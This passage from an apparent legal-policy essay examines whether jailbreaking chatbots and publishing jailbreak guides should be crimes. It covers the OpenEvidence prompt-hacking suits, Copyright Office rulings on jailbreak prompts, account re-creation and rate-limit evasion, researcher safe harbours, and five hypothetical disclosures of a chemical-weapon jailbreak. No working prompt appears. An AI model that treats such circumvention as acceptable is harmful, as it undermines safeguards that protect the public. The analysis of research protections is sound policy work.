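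Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot replied that the questions were outside its scope. Pathway argued that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) does not apply to public websites, and that OpenEvidence had not alleged that the attempt succeeded. Pathway's chief medical officer, a Canadian doctor, had registered under his own name but with an invalid American provider number. Pathway said OpenEvidence's staff had done much the same on Pathway's platform.

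The courts never reached a final judgment on whether prompting can be hacking. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew the case that October, after another competitor, Doximity, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence kept the right to sue again and planned to pursue the allegations in its separate suit against Doximity. Soon afterwards, it settled with the third defendant, Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence and Doximity settled in October 2026.

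A ruling might not have clarified much for ordinary jailbreakers anyway. OpenEvidence accused competitors of seeking its secrets, and the false provider number is more like a fake password than the prompts are. Someone who logs in honestly and persuades a chatbot to explain explosives has neither sought a competitor's secrets nor used a false credential.

### Is a safeguard a digital lock?

Every three years the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions from the DMCA's anti-circumvention rule, section 1201. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption to test AI systems for harmful or undesirable answers, such as biased or sexually explicit ones. The Justice Department and some members of Congress also called for legal protection for AI research.

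The Office refused, mainly because it thought the researchers didn't need an exemption from this law. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* lists three techniques that the Office said do not, by themselves, count as circumvention:

- using jailbreak prompts to get past a model's safeguards
- opening a new account after a ban
- getting round limits on how quickly a user can send requests

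Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the decision to deny an exemption for AI security research was not a judgement on whether the research was good policy (IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024)). According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Office, blamed the researchers' problems on the platforms' control over their own services. She suggested legislators or another agency might be better placed to help.

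One of the supporters' own examples fits her explanation. A letter from the Hacking Policy Council (2024), an advocacy group, cites a study of automated jailbreaking in which researchers kept an experiment small because they faced rate limits and might lose their accounts. An exemption from section 1201 would not have stopped a company from closing those accounts.

Courts do not have to agree with the Office. Microsoft's claims against Storm-2139 depend on the opposite view, that its content filters control access to copyrighted software. Judges in recent cases on web scraping, the automated copying of websites, have also differed on what counts as an access control. In December 2025 a federal judge found that a robots.txt file, which contains instructions for automated programs to stay away, no more controls access than a "keep off the grass" sign does (MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI,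 says robots.txt files don't control access* (2025)). But in 2026 another court held that puzzles and software designed to keep out bots can count as access controls, even when human visitors can see the same pages (Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026)). In July 2026 a judge dismissed a similar suit by Google but let the company refile it (Techdirt's *dmca 1201*).

A filter that blocks an answer is more like the bot detector than the sign. But the bot detector protected existing posts, whereas a jailbroken model usually produces new text. A developer would therefore have to show that the jailbreak gave access to a copyrighted work, such as its software, and not just to an answer the developer wanted to block.

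The next round of exemptions has begun. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* includes the existing exemption for good-faith security research. The head of the Office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which is in doubt. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) groups the medical-device exemption and the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes, but does not specify whether any class covers AI research. Supporters' comments are due on December 7, 2026, and opponents' on February 22, 2027. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

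Even a generous exemption would do little to protect people who publish tools. The Office can exempt the act of breaking a lock but not the separate offence of supplying a tool for it, which was at issue in *Corley*. If a court treated automated jailbreaking software as such a tool, a researcher could be allowed to use it but not to share it.

### Safe harbours for researchers

Many researchers have more reason to fear a closed account or a legal threat than a prosecution. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI developers promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows their disclosure rules (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend the accounts used for it (a technical safe harbour). Longpre's group thought companies' own access programmes were a poor substitute, partly because the programmes were not independent of the companies' interests.

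A 2025 proposal by 34 people for a Disclosure Coordination Center combined legal safe harbours with standard rules of conduct for researchers. This is a fair exchange, because the company knows what it is tolerating and the researcher knows how to stay protected. It also makes it harder for a company to decide after an embarrassing result that the research was in bad faith.

Companies have been slow to extend these promises to jailbreaks. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026, but its customers choose whether to adopt it. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave warned that existing protections might not clearly apply to jailbreaks, because most reporting programmes exclude them and usage policies forbid seeking harmful answers.

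Research that has little to do with security faces a similar gap. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, whose staff campaigned for the DMCA exemption, points out that legal protections and company programmes usually leave out tests for discrimination, inaccuracy or fake intimate images. A safe harbour limited to "security research" could protect someone who gets a chatbot to produce malware but not someone who shows that it gives Black patients worse advice.

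A company can promise only that it won't enforce its own rights. It can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges or a rival from suing over the same jailbreak, and it may withdraw the promise for future research. A statutory defence would be more reliable.

### Reforming the Computer Misuse Act

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no general defence for security research, and British researchers have campaigned for one for years. CyberUp, a campaign backed by security companies, suggests that courts consider whether the benefits of the research outweighed its harms, whether the researcher acted proportionately, what they intended, and whether they were competent.

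In 2023 the Home Office consulted on changing the act but left defences for further work. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, then the security minister, said the government was considering a statutory defence for people who find and report vulnerabilities.

Such a defence would help AI researchers only if "vulnerability" includes jailbreaks. Even then, it might cover testing and private reporting but not publication, so a researcher who released a jailbreak that produces attack code could still face a charge under section 3A, the offence of supplying hacking tools.

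### Intent, audience and payment

The US Congress has already tried to distinguish research from misuse. The DMCA exempts some encryption research, and courts applying the exemption must consider whether the researcher spread the results in a way meant to advance knowledge or in a way that makes law-breaking easier. They must also consider the researcher's training and whether the researcher notified the copyright owner. The exemption did not prevent legal threats against Edward Felten's team in 2001, and it was unclear whether research on watermarks qualified. These factors may help a defendant win at trial, but researchers can't tell from them beforehand what is safe to publish.

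A criminal statute on jailbreak guides would need more definite elements. Requiring intent to help misuse would protect almost every researcher, but also someone who posts a weapons jailbreak to show off. Prosecutors could prove intent from private messages, the guide's example questions, the forum where it appeared, and what the author did after learning the guide had been misused. Some of this evidence can mislead, because researchers also use criminal forums, and a test of whether a model helps with bombs has to include questions about bombs.

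A rule could instead depend on the audience, as the US bomb-making law does when it punishes teaching someone the teacher knows is planning a violent crime. Messages between the teacher and the student might prove that knowledge, but the rule would miss most public posts. Widening the rule to any audience that probably includes criminals would cover DEF CON, academic journals and the open internet.

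Payment is easier to prove, from bank or cryptocurrency records and the seller's advertisements. A rule on payment would cover Storm-2139's providers but miss Trim's free tutorial. A statute that used only the phrase "for profit" could also cover newspapers, people who collect bug bounties and academics who earn royalties. Limiting it to the sale of jailbreaking tools or access to a jailbroken model would work better, but it would still need to exempt security firms that sell testing software to developers.

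### Working detail

A rule that covers only working methods would exempt most academic papers, but it could also exempt a description precise enough for a reader to turn into a prompt within minutes.

To prove that a prompt worked, an expert would have to run it on the model as it stood on the day of publication. The developer would need to keep the old model and its filters, and let the defendant's expert test them too.

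The statute would also have to specify how often the prompt must work. Suppose a prompt succeeds in 30 per cent of independent attempts. A user who tries it five times has about an 83 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). If the law required success more than half the time, the author's guilt would depend on whether the court counted single attempts or sessions of five. Counting several attempts is more realistic, since users can usually try again for free.

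### Severity and prior availability

A rule that required severe harm would exclude jailbreaks that only produce rude jokes. It might also exclude a jailbreak that helps thousands of fraudsters steal small sums, although the total loss could be large. A universal jailbreak unblocks both mildly and severely harmful requests, so a court would have to judge it by the most harmful help it gives.

An expert witness would have to confirm that the model's dangerous answers were accurate. Presenting that evidence in open court could spread the information the law was meant to restrict, while a closed hearing would make it harder for the public to judge whether the prosecution was fair. Anthropic's severity scale could give judges a starting point in hacking cases, but companies designed it to decide what to fix rather than to determine guilt.

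An exception for material that is already available would protect people who repeat widely known information. Dated copies of web pages could prove that a prompt was already public. It would be harder to decide whether a reworded prompt, or a list of old techniques that still work, counts as new.

The exception could also protect the people who spread a jailbreak furthest. If someone posts a new prompt on Monday and 200 people copy it on Tuesday, only the first post would be an offence. The statute could cover copies for a few days, but courts would then have to decide which of the 200 knew the prompt was new. After those few days, banning copies would do little except punish people for repeating something anyone could find.

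### Whether a fix exists

A ban that ends when the developer fixes the problem would encourage private reports and let researchers publish eventually. But without a deadline, a slow company could prolong the ban, and for an open-weight model it would never end.

The developer has most of the evidence, including the date of the report, the changes to its filters and the number of attempts that still succeed. A defendant would need access to those records. The statute would also have to define what counts as a fix. A filter that stops 99 per cent of attempts still lets through about ten in every thousand, and a method that no longer works on one company's model may work on another's.

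A fixed deadline would remove the company's power to delay, but the prompt might still be dangerous when the deadline passes. For the worst jailbreaks, the law could let researchers describe the failure after the deadline while still forbidding them to publish the prompt.

### Five ways to reveal the same jailbreak

The five hypothetical cases below show how the elements work together. In each, someone discovers a universal jailbreak that gets a hosted model to give accurate help with a chemical weapon. No other available model or source gives the same help, and nobody has published the method before.

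- An academic reports the jailbreak, waits for a fix, and publishes a paper that explains the weakness without giving the prompt.
- A speaker reports it, hears nothing for 90 days, and shows the full prompt on a slide at a security conference.
- A journalist films the model answering before there is a fix, but blurs the prompt and the dangerous parts of the answers.
- An anonymous user posts the full prompt on a general AI forum without telling the developer.
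- A seller keeps the prompt secret and advertises access to the jailbroken model on a criminal forum.

The last three rows apply three possible rules. The intent rule punishes anyone who publishes or supplies a jailbreak in order to help someone commit a crime. The weapons rule punishes anyone who knowingly publishes a working, unfixed and previously unavailable method of getting help with a mass-casualty weapon. The sales rule punishes anyone who sells access to a jailbroken model to people they expect to use it for crime.

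| | Academic paper | Conference talk | Journalist's demonstration | Anonymous post | Paid service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal intent | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it | Unknown | Likely, given the advertising |
| Working detail | Withheld | Full prompt | Blurred | Full prompt | Hidden, but customers can use the method |
| Severity | Mass-casualty weapon | Mass-casualty weapon | Mass-casualty weapon | Mass-casualty weapon | Mass-casualty weapon |
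| Fix exists | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Already available | No | No | No | No | No |
| Payment | Salary | Perhaps a fee | Salary | None | Subscriptions |
| Audience | Mainly researchers | Security professionals, then anyone online | General public | Forum users, then anyone online | Mainly criminals |
| Intent rule | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Probably lawful | Probably an offence |
| Weapons rule | Lawful | Offence | Lawful | Offence | Probably lawful |
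| Sales rule | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Offence |

The weapons rule would treat the conference speaker and the anonymous user alike, though the speaker gave the company 90 days to act. Congress or Parliament could add a defence for people who report a jailbreak and wait before publishing it. But an attacker can use the prompt on the slide as easily as the one on the forum, so the defence would protect the speaker but make the public less safe.

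A narrower defence would let the speaker publicly name the company and describe the failure, but show the prompt only to a regulator or an independent tester. The audience couldn't check the claim, but the company would still face publicity for ignoring the report. This would be a reasonable compromise for weapons jailbreaks if an independent tester were available and free to announce the result. For lesser harms, the speaker should be able to publish everything once the deadline has passed.

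If the blurring failed in one frame and the full prompt was visible, the broadcast would contain a working method and the journalist would break the weapons rule. The rule should therefore require the publisher to know that the method is in the publication. It would still cover a journalist who learned of the mistake and left the film online.

The seller has the clearest criminal purpose but never publishes the prompt, so a ban on publishing methods would probably not cover the service. A legislature would need the sales rule as well, or a weapons rule that also covers giving people access to a jailbroken model, and neither rule would need to mention guides.

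Of the five, the anonymous post fits the weapons rule best, but only the seller would be harder to find than the user who posted it. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the user knew the prompt worked for chemical weapons. A user who had tested it only on harmless requests might know that it bypassed the safeguards without knowing how dangerous it was. The law could punish recklessness instead, but it would then also threaten researchers who publish a general jailbreak without testing it on every kind of weapon. Many of them avoid those tests because a successful one would give them dangerous information that they don't want and may not lawfully keep.
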